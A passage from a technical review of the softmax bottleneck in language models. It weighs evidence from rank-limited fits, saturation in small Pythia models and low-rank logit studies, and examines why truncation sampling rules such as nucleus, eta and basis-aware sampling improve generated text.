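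Izzo also computed frequencies from window starts alone, which are the exact target of the training loss. The models' predictions were closer to the frequencies from the whole corpus, probably because those are based on about 2,000 times as many occurrences. So the models generalize across positions, but apparently not well enough to get the average right for short, ambiguous fragments. Among frequent, high-entropy contexts, longer ones had smaller errors (a rank correlation of −0.70). Izzo suggests that a longer input may let a transformer express more distributions. Another possibility is that the next token depends less on the missing earlier text when the context is longer.

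### A free fit of the same rank

Izzo then tested the rank limit directly by removing the network. Each of the 83,963 contexts got its own hidden state of 2,560 numbers, the hidden size of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and all contexts shared one output matrix. An optimizer adjusted the hidden states and the matrix to minimize the cross-entropy with the empirical distributions. The result has the same rank limit as the trained model but none of the architecture's other limits, so its error is an upper bound on the error that the rank limit makes unavoidable for these contexts.

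The fit came far closer to the data than any trained model, including the 12-billion-parameter one, whose hidden state is twice as long. Most of the measured error for this sample must therefore come from something other than the softmax bottleneck. Izzo concludes that Yang and colleagues' hypothesis that natural language is high-rank does not hold for these contexts.

It is less clear how far this result extends. The fit has only about 33 contexts per dimension, whereas training involves about 300 billion predictions that all use the same output matrix. Izzo acknowledges this but points out that the sampled contexts occur about 254 billion times in total. However, at least 94% of those occurrences come from the 8,444 contexts that each occur over a million times. The total therefore measures how much text went into the counts, but gives little indication of how many different distributions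 the matrix had to fit. A stronger test would keep the fitted matrix fixed and fit only the hidden states for contexts that weren't used to choose it.

Many of the distributions were also easy to model. About 38% of the contexts occur fewer than 1,000 times, so each has fewer than 1,000 different continuations. Zucchet and colleagues' result implies that, with a hidden size of 2,560, a single well-chosen matrix can handle any number of distributions over up to 1,280 tokens each. Two dimensions are enough for contexts with only one possible continuation.

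This weakens the objection about sample size, since adding more contexts with few continuations would not, in principle, force any error. But it also limits what we can conclude about language from the fit. The context "There are some pretty serious challenges, like" has one recorded continuation in the Pile, but its true distribution covers many words. A matrix that reproduces the recorded continuations may not be able to reproduce the true distribution.

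Total variation distance can also be small when the relative probabilities of unlikely tokens are badly wrong. Suppose 40,000 unlikely tokens should share 1% of the probability evenly, but a model divides the whole 1% evenly among ten of them. Those ten tokens are then 4,000 times too likely, but the distance is only about 0.01. Izzo's result is good evidence that the rank limit doesn't cause the large errors in total variation. It doesn't show whether the limit causes errors in the relative probabilities of unlikely tokens, where errors were most likely to occur.

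### A restricted output layer on a finished network

An earlier experiment avoids the small-sample problem. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) froze several trained networks, including Pythia models and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and trained new output layers of limited rank on about 150 million tokens of text. Freezing the networks kept their hidden states fixed, so a narrow output layer could not interfere with the networks' learning. Perplexity rose noticeably only when the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size.

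The test probably overstates the harm below that point, because the networks had learned hidden states suited to a wider layer. It could also miss some harm above that point, because even the widest layer in each comparison had only d dimensions. Even so, cutting the rank to 2,000 at a hidden size of 4,096 did no noticeable harm, which suggests that the rank limit was not causing large losses at that size.

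Another estimate in the same paper seems to suggest the opposite. Godey and colleagues put the next-token probabilities after every four-token context in several corpora into a table and measured how well a low-rank table could approximate it. With 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions, the error was half the size of the original table, with size measured as the square root of the sum of squared entries. The error became negligible only at 10,000 to 15,000 dimensions.

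This table contains probabilities, however, while the softmax bottleneck limits the rank of the logits, which can be very different from the rank of the probabilities. For example, if 50,000 contexts are each certain to be followed by a different token, the table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its rank is 50,000, and the best approximation of rank 1,000 misses 98% of the sum of squared entries. Yet logits of rank 2 can reproduce the same table to any desired precision. The estimate of 10,000 to 15,000 dimensions therefore doesn't measure how long a hidden state needs to be, and it doesn't conflict with Izzo's fit.

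### Noise between runs and error they share

To measure how much of the error is random, Izzo used repeated training runs from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which includes ten runs for each of five Pythia model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

Let m be the average prediction over many runs for some context, q the data, and s² the average squared distance of a single run from m. Then, on average,

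squared distance from a run to the data = ‖m − q‖² + s²

squared distance between two runs = 2s²

Runs are therefore farther from the data than from each other exactly when the error they share, ‖m − q‖², is larger than the noise, s². Total variation distance doesn't split exactly into these two terms, but the comparison is still a rough guide. On this reading, noise exceeds shared error only in the smallest of the three sizes that Izzo compared.

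Distances to the data clustered near 0 and near 1, while distances between runs were mostly moderate, with a second cluster near 0 that grew during training. Izzo takes this to mean that models of a given size learn a common "expected transformer distribution" plus random noise.

The output layer doesn't account for all of the shared error. Much of it comes from rare contexts, where the continuation in the corpus is an accident that every run is right not to fit. Shared error makes up a larger part of the total in larger models because the noise shrinks faster. This trend doesn't implicate the output layer, since larger Pythia models have longer hidden states and therefore a looser rank limit. The available runs stop at 410 million parameters, so there is no measurement of how much of the error in larger models is noise.

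Noise can be considerable even when averages look stable. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy was nearly the same across runs of a given size, except for two runs at 410 million parameters that had sudden spikes in loss. But the runs often gave different answers to the same multiple-choice questions, and their agreement settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

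Errors can also appear and disappear during a training run. Izzo found single checkpoints of the 410-million- and 2.8-billion-parameter models that gave one meaningless token nearly all the probability in short contexts. The average training loss can hide this temporary effect because short contexts are a tiny part of training. Someone who analyzed only one such checkpoint might have mistaken the effect for a lasting bias. In the larger models, though, the worst-matched tenth of contexts stayed much the same across checkpoints, so many of those mismatches persist.

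### Low rank over longer continuations

Izzo's fit concerns only the next token. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for low rank in logits further ahead. They made a table in which each row is an opening text, or history, and each column pairs a possible continuation, or future, with a token that might follow it. Each entry is the token's logit after the model has read the history followed by the future. For example, one entry is the logit of "sat" after the history "She poured a cup of" and the future "tea and".

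The softmax bottleneck doesn't imply that this larger table has low rank. Even in a model with a hidden size of 1, the single hidden number could depend on the history and the future in any way, so a thousand histories and a thousand futures could produce a table of rank 1,000. If the larger table does have low rank, the cause must be in the data or in how the network combines texts.

Golowich and colleagues used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, usually with the 50 most likely tokens after each future. They tested OLMo, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, as well as Mamba, which doesn't use transformers' attention mechanism. In most cases, the i-th singular value of the table was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α slightly above 1/2. When α is above 1/2, a fixed rank can achieve a given relative accuracy however large the table becomes, whereas below 1/2 the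 required rank grows in proportion to the table. α was 0.536 for OLMo 7B and 0.374 for an untrained 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, so the structure emerges during training.

The structure is strong enough to use for generating text. Golowich and colleagues expressed a prompt as a weighted combination of other texts, then generated a continuation by combining the model's logits for those texts with the same weights. The 15-token continuations often reflected the original prompt, even when the other texts were scrambled nonsense.

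"Low rank" is still a generous description. When α is above 1/2, the relative error of the best rank-r approximation shrinks in proportion to r^(1/2 − α). With α = 0.536, the exponent is −0.036, so halving the error in a table of unlimited size would take over 200 million times the rank. Finite tables are easier to approximate, but the result depends on α exceeding 1/2, which it does by only 0.036, and Golowich and colleagues note that the fitted α tends to fall slightly as the tables grow.

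In a second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) measured the average absolute error of a rank-r approximation to the logits of OLMo 2 1B. The error fell in proportion to about r^(−0.1), so going from rank 5 to rank 500 would reduce it by only 37%. The paper's main theorem, on learning a copy of such a model efficiently from queries, requires the error to fall much faster.

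Neither paper compares the logits with the models' training text, so the results describe structure in the models' output and provide no evidence of harm. The low rank could reflect real regularities in language that a good model should capture. The dominant patterns among histories overlapped substantially for every pair of trained models, including pairs with different architectures, which supports this explanation. The networks could instead be oversimplifying how histories and futures interact. Distinguishing the two explanations would require checking whether the parts of the table that a low-rank approximation misses are also the parts that the model gets wrong.

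### Late losses in small models

The most direct claim that the bottleneck has damaged real models concerns small ones. Godey and colleagues found that the loss of Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters fell for most of training and then rose again, even on text from the training corpus, a pattern researchers call saturation. For the 160-million-parameter model, perplexity on LAMBADA rose from 24.6 at the best checkpoint to 32.9 at the end of training, and accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, dropped from 79.6% to 73.4%. Van der Wal and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy across their repeated runs at every size except 410 million, so the pattern was not an accident of a single run.

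Godey and colleagues connected the decline to the output matrix. In the small models, its singular values gradually became more equal during training, as if the matrix were making full use of its dimensions. Then, around the time performance fell, a few values suddenly came to dominate the rest. This did not happen in larger models. Together with the threshold of about 1,000 dimensions from the frozen networks, this difference suggested that the hidden states of small models have too few dimensions to express the required distributions.

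This argument is incomplete, because a limit on what a model can express may stop it from improving but can't make it worse. The best checkpoint of the 160-million-parameter model had the same hidden size and vocabulary as the final one, so the final model could have expressed the better predictions too. Something in training moved it away from them. A narrow layer might still be responsible if it distorts the training signal, as Godey and Artzi argue.

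Later experiments show that a narrow hidden state is not enough to cause saturation. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-million-parameter OLMo-style model with the same configuration as the smallest Pythia model. The only architectural difference was that the new model ran attention and the feed-forward layer one after the other instead of in parallel. The Pythia model's loss rose late in training and its output matrix collapsed. Neither happened in the new model, although its output layer was just as narrow.

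Kulkarni and colleagues also trained a version on less data with smaller batches. The effective rank of its output matrix, which measures how evenly the singular values are spread, became very low, but the loss did not rise. So a low effective rank doesn't necessarily harm the model either. Across 108 models, effective rank depended strongly on training settings such as batch size and weight decay, and did not reliably predict performance. These models had at most 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, so the results may not apply to large models, but small models are the ones that saturate.

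The order of the data also matters. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models on the same samples in different orders. With random order, the output matrices of models with up to 160 million parameters showed the late collapse. The collapse was weaker when the samples were sorted by word frequency, by the age at which people learn the words, or by the variety of verbs. Sorting also changed when the models saw code, abstracts and web pages, so it isn't clear which aspect of the order helped. The hidden size and the data were the same throughout, so the collapse can't depend on those alone.

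Conflicts between training examples are another possible explanation. *Gradient dissent in language model training and saturation*, a poster by Mircea, Lobacheva and Rish, splits the training signal into a part that raises the correct token's score and a part that lowers the scores of the others. As small models saturated, the two parts grew very large and pointed in nearly opposite directions, so they mostly cancelled. This happened mainly for the many rare tokens. The poster does not settle whether the underlying cause is limited capacity or the dynamics of training.

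In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found a related conflict between examples early in training, when improvement slows abruptly. Around that point, changes that lowered the loss on some tokens increasingly raised it on others. This cancellation reduced overall progress about tenfold, while the individual changes also became smaller, which reduced it by a factor of only 1.5. The slowdown also occurred in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, so it is not limited to models with very short hidden states, though larger models reached a lower loss before it began. The narrow output matrix that all examples share could be one reason they conflict, but they also share the rest of the network's weights, and these experiments did not vary the output layer separately.

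## Why discarding unlikely tokens improves generated text

Izzo's fit doesn't show whether the rank limit distorts the relative probabilities of unlikely tokens. Programs that generate text often discard those tokens, which usually improves the text. Finlayson and colleagues proposed that this works because it removes errors caused by the softmax bottleneck. But discarding unlikely tokens would also remove errors in their probabilities that have other causes, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the bottleneck is responsible.

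### Five truncation rules

A truncation rule chooses which tokens to keep, sets the probabilities of all others to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) lists top-k, nucleus (also called top-p), min-p and epsilon sampling as widely used rules. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) introduced epsilon sampling and a refinement of it called eta sampling.

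To compare the rules, suppose a model with a slightly larger vocabulary continues "She poured a cup of" with tea (50%), coffee (30%), water (12%), milk (5%), soup (2%), gravel (0.8%) or "the" (0.2%). H is the entropy of this distribution.

| Rule | Tokens it keeps | Setting | Kept here | Probability kept | New probability of tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | The k most likely | k = 2 | tea, coffee | 80% | 62.5% |
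| Nucleus | The fewest top tokens that add up to at least p | p = 0.9 | tea to water | 92% | 54.3% |
| Min-p | Those at least a given fraction as likely as the top token | 0.05 | tea to milk | 97% | 51.5% |
| Epsilon | Those above ε | ε = 0.01 | tea to soup | 99% | 50.5% |
| Eta | Those above ε or √ε · e^(−H), whichever is smaller | ε = 0.01 | tea to soup | 99% | 50.5% |

Epsilon and eta sampling use the same threshold here because the entropy is low (1.24 nats), which makes √ε · e^(−H) equal to 0.029, larger than ε. They differ when many tokens are plausible. Suppose 2,000 names are equally likely after "My name is", with a probability of 0.0005 each. At ε = 0.0009, a realistic setting, epsilon sampling would discard all of them, while eta sampling would keep them because its threshold drops to 0.000015.

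Nucleus sampling has trouble with the opposite case, where one token has nearly all the probability. GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 96% after "Donald", so nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 discards every other token, including other valid surnames.

All five rules keep some number of the most probable tokens. As Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) point out in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, one of any two such rules therefore always keeps every token the other keeps. The total variation distance between the two resulting distributions is 1 minus the smaller total probability kept divided by the larger. For top-k and nucleus sampling here, that is 1 − 0.80/0.92 = 0.13. None of these rules can discard a token and keep a less likely one.

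### Small errors add up over a text

Suppose a model gives 1% of the probability at every step to tokens that make no sense. A text of 200 tokens then contains two of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. For 90% of such texts to contain none, the model would have to give these tokens about 0.05% of the probability at each step. Yet the 1% error raises the average loss by only 0.01 nats.

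A bad token can also spoil the text after it, since it becomes part of the context. Hewitt and colleagues showed this with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of which words followed the previous four. They mixed a little of the uniform distribution into its predictions. Once the model drew a word that had never followed the previous four, it had no counts for the new context either, and the text turned into nonsense. Neural networks handle unfamiliar contexts much better, but they can still have this problem.

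Truncation made a large difference for GPT-2. The scores below are for MAUVE, an automatic measure that compares a collection of generated texts with human texts on a scale from 0 to 100 and penalizes both implausible text and a lack of variety. Hewitt and colleagues took the plain-sampling scores from earlier work with the same setup.

| | GPT-2 Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
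| Plain sampling | 58.9 | 37.3 | 84.5 | 88.2 |
| Nucleus | 87.4 | 91.7 | 93.2 | 94.4 |
| Eta | 88.0 | 92.0 | 93.5 | 94.2 |

If GPT-2's probabilities were correct, plain sampling would reproduce the distribution of human text, and discarding tokens could only make the match worse. The table is therefore good evidence that truncation removes real errors. But it doesn't suggest that these errors depend mainly on the hidden size, because nucleus sampling adds 28.5 points for GPT-2 Small and 54.4 for GPT-2 Medium, which has the longer hidden state.

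### When a threshold removes every impossible token

Call a token impossible in some context if its true probability there is zero. Finlayson and colleagues proved that a high enough threshold removes all impossible tokens if the model doesn't underestimate any token too much. Specifically, they assume that for some number δ and every token i,

log p*ᵢ − log p̂ᵢ ≤ δ

This means every token gets at least e^(−δ) times its true probability. By the theorem, no token's probability can then exceed its true value by more than 1 − e^(−δ).

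For the proof, note that both distributions add up to 1, so any excess on token i has to come from the other tokens:

p̂ᵢ − p*ᵢ = Σ_{k≠i} (p*ₖ − p̂ₖ) ≤ (1 − e^(−δ)) Σ_{k≠i} p*ₖ ≤ 1 − e^(−δ)

The first inequality follows from the assumption, and the second holds because the true probabilities of the other tokens add up to at most 1. The model therefore gives an impossible token a probability of at most 1 − e^(−δ), so any token with a higher model probability must be possible.

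The three-token model from the proofs underestimates token 3 the most, giving it 17.4% when its true probability is 30%. That is 0.58 times the true value, so the theorem sets the threshold at 1 − 0.58 = 0.42. This threshold correctly removes token 1, which is impossible but gets 33.2% from the model. It also removes token 3.

The proof doesn't depend on the hidden size, and it also holds for errors from bad data or unfinished training. Finlayson and colleagues use the bottleneck only to argue that a suitable δ exists, on the grounds that the model's log-probability matrix is a reasonably good low-rank approximation of the true one. Their only explicit limit on the underestimate is the negative logarithm of the smallest probability the model outputs. For a uniform prediction over GPT-2's vocabulary, this limit gives a threshold of 1 − 1/50,257, which would discard every token.

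People use thresholds far lower than the theorem justifies. The theorem guarantees a threshold of 0.001 only if the model underestimates no token's probability by more than about 0.1% of its true value. If the model gives even one token half its true probability, the guaranteed threshold rises to 0.5, which at most one token can exceed.

The guarantee is this demanding partly because δ doesn't account for how common a token is. Halving the probability of a one-in-a-million token frees almost no probability for other tokens, but it raises δ as much as halving the probability of a common one. Total variation distance gives a better bound. No token's excess can be larger than this distance, so a threshold equal to it also removes every impossible token. If the model halves the probability of the one-in-a-million token and underestimates no others, the distance is 0.0000005.

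Even this bound rarely justifies the usual settings. In four fifths of Izzo's contexts, the distance between model and data was above 0.0056, which is higher than any value Hewitt and colleagues tried for epsilon or eta sampling.

Low thresholds probably work because the excess probability is spread over many tokens. If impossible tokens receive 1% of the probability in total, fewer than ten of them can have more than 0.1% each, and if 10,000 of them share it evenly, none do. The theorem doesn't establish whether real errors are spread out like this, which has to be tested empirically.

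In *Decoding Game*, Chen, Hagrass and Klusowski (2024) derived truncation without assuming anything about the cause of the errors. In their game, a player chooses the probabilities for the next token. An opponent then picks the true distribution, which can be any within total variation distance ε of the model's. The player's score is the average log of the true probability of the chosen token. If the player gives any chance to a token with a model probability of ε or less, the opponent can make that token impossible, and the score becomes minus infinity. The player must therefore discard all such tokens. Chen and colleagues proved that discarding the tail and rescaling the rest is approximately the best strategy.

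They also object that the bottleneck may be too narrow an explanation, because overestimation has many possible sources. A weakness of their own framework is that its score favors likely text even when the model is exactly right, in which case the best strategy is always to choose the most likely text. Some of the truncation in the framework therefore results from how text is scored and is unrelated to the model's errors.

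### Using the output matrix to find suspect tokens

A threshold can't remove a bad token and keep a good one when the model gives the bad token a higher probability. Finlayson and colleagues designed basis-aware sampling for this case. It relies on the matching condition, Wᵀp̂ = Wᵀp*, which means that the model's distribution p̂ and the true distribution p* give the same probability-weighted average of the rows of W. If every distribution with that average gives a token nonzero probability, the true distribution must do so too.

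The method combines this with the assumption behind the threshold theorem. To check token i, a linear program looks for a distribution p that satisfies

pᵢ = 0, Σⱼ pⱼ = 1, 0 ≤ pⱼ ≤ e^δ p̂ⱼ for every j, and Wᵀp = Wᵀp̂

If such a distribution exists, token i might be impossible, so the sampler rejects it and draws again. Otherwise, the sampler accepts the token.

Finlayson and colleagues apply this to the three-token model, with W = (0.55, 0.71, 0.29) and δ = log 1.9. The average row is 0.585. No token's true probability can exceed 1.9 times its model probability, so the three true probabilities are at most 0.63, 0.95 and 0.32.

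| Token | Model probability | Distribution without this token that has the right average row | Within the caps? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | (0, 0.70, 0.30) | Yes | Reject |
| 2 | 0.50 | None, since the average could be at most 0.55 | – | Accept |
| 3 | 0.17 | (0.78, 0.22, 0) | No, token 1 exceeds 0.63 | Accept |

The sampler rejects token 1 and keeps token 3, which is only about half as likely. No threshold could do this.

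This result depends on both assumptions. With the same δ, the threshold theorem gives a threshold of 1 − 1/1.9 = 0.47, which would keep only token 2. The matching condition without the caps would also confirm only token 2, because (0.78, 0.22, 0) has the right average row. The result also depends on δ. If the factor were below about 1.74 instead of 1.9, the caps would exclude (0, 0.70, 0.30) and the sampler would accept token 1. If it were above about 2.35, the sampler would reject token 3 as well.

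The calculation is slow for a real vocabulary. With GPT-2, the linear program has 50,257 unknowns, and the only reasonably fast solver took about a minute per check. Finlayson and colleagues therefore replaced the d equations of the matching condition with about 20, for the directions in which W is strongest, which reduced the time per check to about a second. Tokens with a probability above 1 − e^(−δ) don't need a check, so the program typically runs once every ten tokens and adds an average of about 0.1 seconds per token.

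This shortcut makes the results harder to interpret. More distributions can satisfy a smaller set of equations, so the sampler rejects every token the full version would reject and possibly many more. In effect, it allows for the errors of a model with a hidden size of about 20, but GPT-2's output layer has 768 to 1,600 dimensions and may be able to give some of the rejected tokens exactly the right probability.

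### The GPT-2 experiments

Finlayson and colleagues tested the method on the first 35 tokens of 5,000 web texts. They mainly compared eta sampling with a basis-aware version that takes its δ from the eta threshold. To make the comparison fair, they chose settings at which both methods rejected the same share of tokens in human text.

At the settings that had scored best on separate validation text, no method won at every model size. The basis-aware version beat eta sampling for the two larger models. A version based on nucleus sampling did much worse in preliminary tests. The clearest gains in MAUVE came with stricter settings, which bring generation closer to greedy decoding:

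| | GPT-2 Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eta | 85.0 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| Basis-aware eta | 87.8 | 92.2 | 88.4 | 89.6 |
| Gain | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Human judges favored the basis-aware text less strongly. At a moderate setting (η = 0.002), they preferred it in 43% of comparisons and the eta text in 38%, with ties in the rest. At a much stricter setting (η = 0.024), they preferred the basis-aware text in 48% and the eta text in 47%.

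The basis-aware sampler's results on individual predictions are also mixed. After "Taylor", GPT-2 gives "Sw" a probability of 0.22%, probably because its row in W is similar to that of "Swift". The sampler rejects "Sw" and keeps "Hanson", which has a probability of 0.17%. But in Finlayson and colleagues' full list for this context, it also rejects the common surnames "Lee" and "Martin" while keeping "Kits", which has about the same probability. At the strictest settings, a basis-aware version of epsilon sampling sometimes rejects every token.

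The most direct evidence about the bottleneck comes from varying the number of equations. Finlayson and colleagues increased the number from zero to about 30 for GPT-2 XL while holding the share of rejected human tokens constant, and MAUVE rose. They take this as direct evidence that correcting for the bottleneck reduces errors. The result does suggest that W contains useful information about which tokens are suspect.

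But tokens whose rows resemble the right token's row could also get too much probability because the network computes a slightly wrong hidden state, even though a better one was available. One useful control would be to take the equations from a random matrix. Another would be to run the full program on a small sample of tokens and count the rejections that remain when the method uses all of W.

The gains were clearest close to greedy decoding, which is also a little surprising. Godey and Artzi's construction shows that a hidden size of 2 can be enough to get the most likely token right, so one would expect the bottleneck to matter more when sampling includes more unlikely tokens.

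Finlayson and colleagues also found that truncation raises the rank of GPT-2 XL's log-probability matrix far above 1,600. They suggest this may be why high-rank output layers have seemed unnecessary. However, a higher rank doesn't mean that the truncated distribution is closer to the true one.

### Smoothing as a rival explanation

Hewitt and colleagues explain the excess probability in the tail by the loss function. The loss for a token has no upper limit, so a model that gives almost no probability to a token that then occurs pays a heavy penalty. Training therefore favors leaving some probability on every token. They describe the result as a mixture:

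p̂ = λp* + (1 − λ)Q

Here Q is a nearly uniform distribution over the vocabulary and λ is close to 1. Truncation is meant to undo the mixing by removing tokens that get their probability only from Q.

Training can strongly favor reserving some probability for unpredictable tokens. Suppose that one time in a hundred, the model can't predict the next token, which is equally likely to be any of 50,000 tokens. If the model spreads a millionth of its probability evenly over those 50,000 tokens, its loss on each unpredictable token is 24.6 nats. If it spreads 1% over them instead, that loss falls to 15.4 nats, and the loss on each of the other 99 predictions rises by 0.01 nats. Reserving 1% therefore lowers the average loss by about 0.08 nats.

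This incentive exists at any hidden size. It should weaken as a model learns which tokens are impossible, whereas errors from the bottleneck should shrink as the hidden size grows. Smoothing should also spread the excess probability almost evenly, while the bottleneck should add more to some tokens than others because of their rows in W.

The assumption of an even spread looks too simple. Even if Q had a weight of 20%, it would contribute only about 0.000004 to the probability of each of GPT-2's tokens. Hewitt and colleagues tested thresholds for eta sampling that are 75 to 1,000 times as high. Either the excess is much less even than they assume, or these thresholds discard many good tokens. The excess probability on "Sw" after "Taylor" is one example of an uneven error.

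Eta sampling did well in tests reported in the paper that introduced it. In about 300 comparisons of long documents from GPT-2 Large, human judges preferred it to nucleus sampling 53% to 40%. Another test used openings that ended in a repeated phrase. GPT-2 Large kept repeating in 47% of its continuations with nucleus sampling but in only 26% with eta sampling, because nucleus sampling had often discarded every alternative. These results support the choice of threshold, but they would be just as likely if the errors had a different cause.

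LeBrun and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that the bottleneck is not the only cause, since their models gave too much probability to garbled text even though the output layer could express the target distribution exactly.

The softmax function contributes in a simpler way, because it can't output zero. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) derives softmax sampling from a trade-off between high scores and high entropy, in which the slope of the entropy term becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. Replacing this term with a quadratic penalty gives sparsemax, which assigns low-scoring tokens a probability of exactly zero. But a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would be harmless, so softmax's inability to output zero doesn't explain why the tail gets enough probability to matter.

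### How much probability the tail should get

If models gave the tail too much probability overall, people would choose tail tokens less often than the models predict. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often people choose tail tokens and how much probability models give them. They tested five open models, from GPT-2 XL to Falcon 2 11B, on fiction, news and Wikipedia articles.

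| Rule | Human tokens the rule would discard | Model probability it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.8% | 18% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% | 8% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 8.8% | 8% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 4.7% | 4% |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0003 | 4.2% | 4% |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 5.3% | 5% |

The two columns are nearly equal, so on average these models seem to assign about the right total probability to the tail. An excess of several percentage points, as with strong smoothing, would be visible here. An excess of half a point might not be, but it would still put at least one bad token in most 200-token texts.

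Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that agreement on average doesn't prove the models are accurate. Too much probability in some contexts could cancel out too little in others. The human texts may also be harder to predict than typical training text, which would raise the first column and hide some excess.

A model can also give the tail the right total probability but divide it wrongly among the tokens. Suppose the tail should have 5% of the probability, all of it on 20 unusual but suitable words, and the model spreads that 5% over thousands of tokens. People would choose tail tokens as often as the model predicts, but nearly all the tokens sampled from the model's tail would be bad, so truncation would improve the text. The bottleneck could cause such errors, but so could a network that hasn't learned enough about rare words.

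The harm from discarding good tokens also adds up over a text. If a rule excludes 4% of the tokens people choose, and the exclusions are independent, it could produce only about 3 in 10,000 human passages of 200 tokens. Real exclusions tend to cluster, so the true share is probably higher. In tests on 1.8 million generated texts, classifiers that used only predictability and variety of wording could usually tell them from human writing.

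### Tests on current models

Tests on newer models mostly measure accuracy on problems with one right answer, where truncation can help even if the model's probabilities are perfect. For example, if a model gives one answer 90% and another 10%, and these probabilities match how often each is correct, sampling picks the correct answer 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Always picking the more likely answer raises this to 90%. Higher accuracy after truncation is therefore weak evidence that the probabilities are wrong, and even weaker evidence that the softmax bottleneck is the cause.

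In *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, Li, Su and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the benefit to gaps in the model's knowledge. They measured how often tokens of a given rank were correct in worked solutions. When Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its top token a probability above 80%, that token was correct 90.7% of the time and the second-ranked token 3.9%. When the model was less confident, even the top token was often wrong. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, they had the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B answer each question eight times and took the most common answer. That answer was correct for 30.2% of questions with plain sampling, 38.7% with min-p and 39.2% with epsilon sampling. Setting the threshold from the measured correctness raised accuracy to 40.8%.

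Larger models often show no gain from discarding unlikely tokens (truncation). In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested thirteen open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. Seven models lost at most 10 percentage points on MMLU-Pro when the temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax, rose from 0.7 to 1.3. La Rosa tested truncation on six of these and found no improvement over plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. The largest of 96 differences was 3.3 points, but with only 50 questions per test, the data can't rule out gains of up to 9 points.

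The other six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, mainly because they produced text that never reached an answer. La Rosa tested four of them with truncation, and the best rule brought their accuracy at a temperature of 1.3 back to within six points of their accuracy at 0.7.

Raising the temperature moves probability to unlikely tokens, whether or not the original probabilities were right. Suppose that at T = 1, one token is likely and 100,000 others are each a ten-millionth as likely. Together, the others have about 1% of the probability. Their share falls to 0.001% at T = 0.7 and rises to 29% at T = 1.3. Truncation therefore removes little at low temperatures, and at high temperatures it mostly removes probability that the higher temperature added.

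Temperature also affects comparisons between truncation rules. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes top-k, top-p and min-p as extremely sensitive to temperature, and proposes cutting the list where the sorted logits drop sharply, a position that doesn't depend on temperature. But according to La Rosa, the three older rules scored within a point of each other on GSM8K at T = 1 in that paper, and the rules' scores diverged only above T = 2.

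Khanbayov and Kurban likewise found only small differences in accuracy at T = 1. The gap was at most 2.4 percentage points in the eight pairs of rules for which they measured it, even though the rules nearly always produced different texts. They also cite Schaeffer and colleagues' reanalysis of min-p, in which its reported advantage disappeared once every rule got the same amount of tuning. This is a reason to be cautious about the gains of basis-aware sampling, which are similarly small.

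La Rosa's results don't suggest that the width of the output layer determines which models need truncation. Gemma 4 E4B has a smaller hidden state than Llama 3.1 8B, both in absolute terms and relative to its vocabulary, yet it kept its accuracy while Llama 3.1 8B lost 38 points on MMLU-Pro. Hermes 3 8B, which was trained differently from the same base model as Llama 3.1 8B, lost only 19.

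## Which biases the output layer can and cannot explain

Llama 3.1 8B and Hermes 3 8B have output layers of the same size, so any difference in how well they perform at high temperatures must come from training. Similar comparisons can show whether the softmax bottleneck could cause other biases. They work best when it is clear what an error from the bottleneck would look like.

### Signs of a bottleneck error

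A bottleneck error is the error that remains even when a model has the best possible hidden state for a context. In the cup-of-tea model, this error makes tea 0.065 too high, coffee 0.130 too low and soup 0.065 too high. These errors are a multiple of (1, −2, 1), which defines the model's fixed relation between the three tokens. The relation makes p̂(tea) · p̂(soup) equal to p̂(coffee)², but in the data the product is 0.015 and the square is 0.141. Whenever the product is smaller than the square in the data, the model gives tea and soup too much probability and coffee too little.

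The model's outputs satisfy the relation in every context, including those where they are accurate, so checking the outputs alone cannot identify errors. One has to show that the true distribution p* breaks the relation.

More training text would not remove an error caused by the softmax bottleneck. A larger hidden dimension d would shrink it, and so would an output layer without the rank limit. A token should also tend to get too much probability when its row in the output matrix W resembles the row of a likely token. But a network that computes a poor hidden state produces errors with a similar pattern, because its logits come from the same rows.

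The matching condition, Wᵀp̂ = Wᵀp*, helps separate these two causes, because a pure bottleneck error satisfies it and an error from a poor hidden state violates it. In the cup-of-tea model, the best hidden state, h = 1, gives an average row of 1.575, the same as in the data. If the network computed h = 0.5 instead, the average row would be 1.32.

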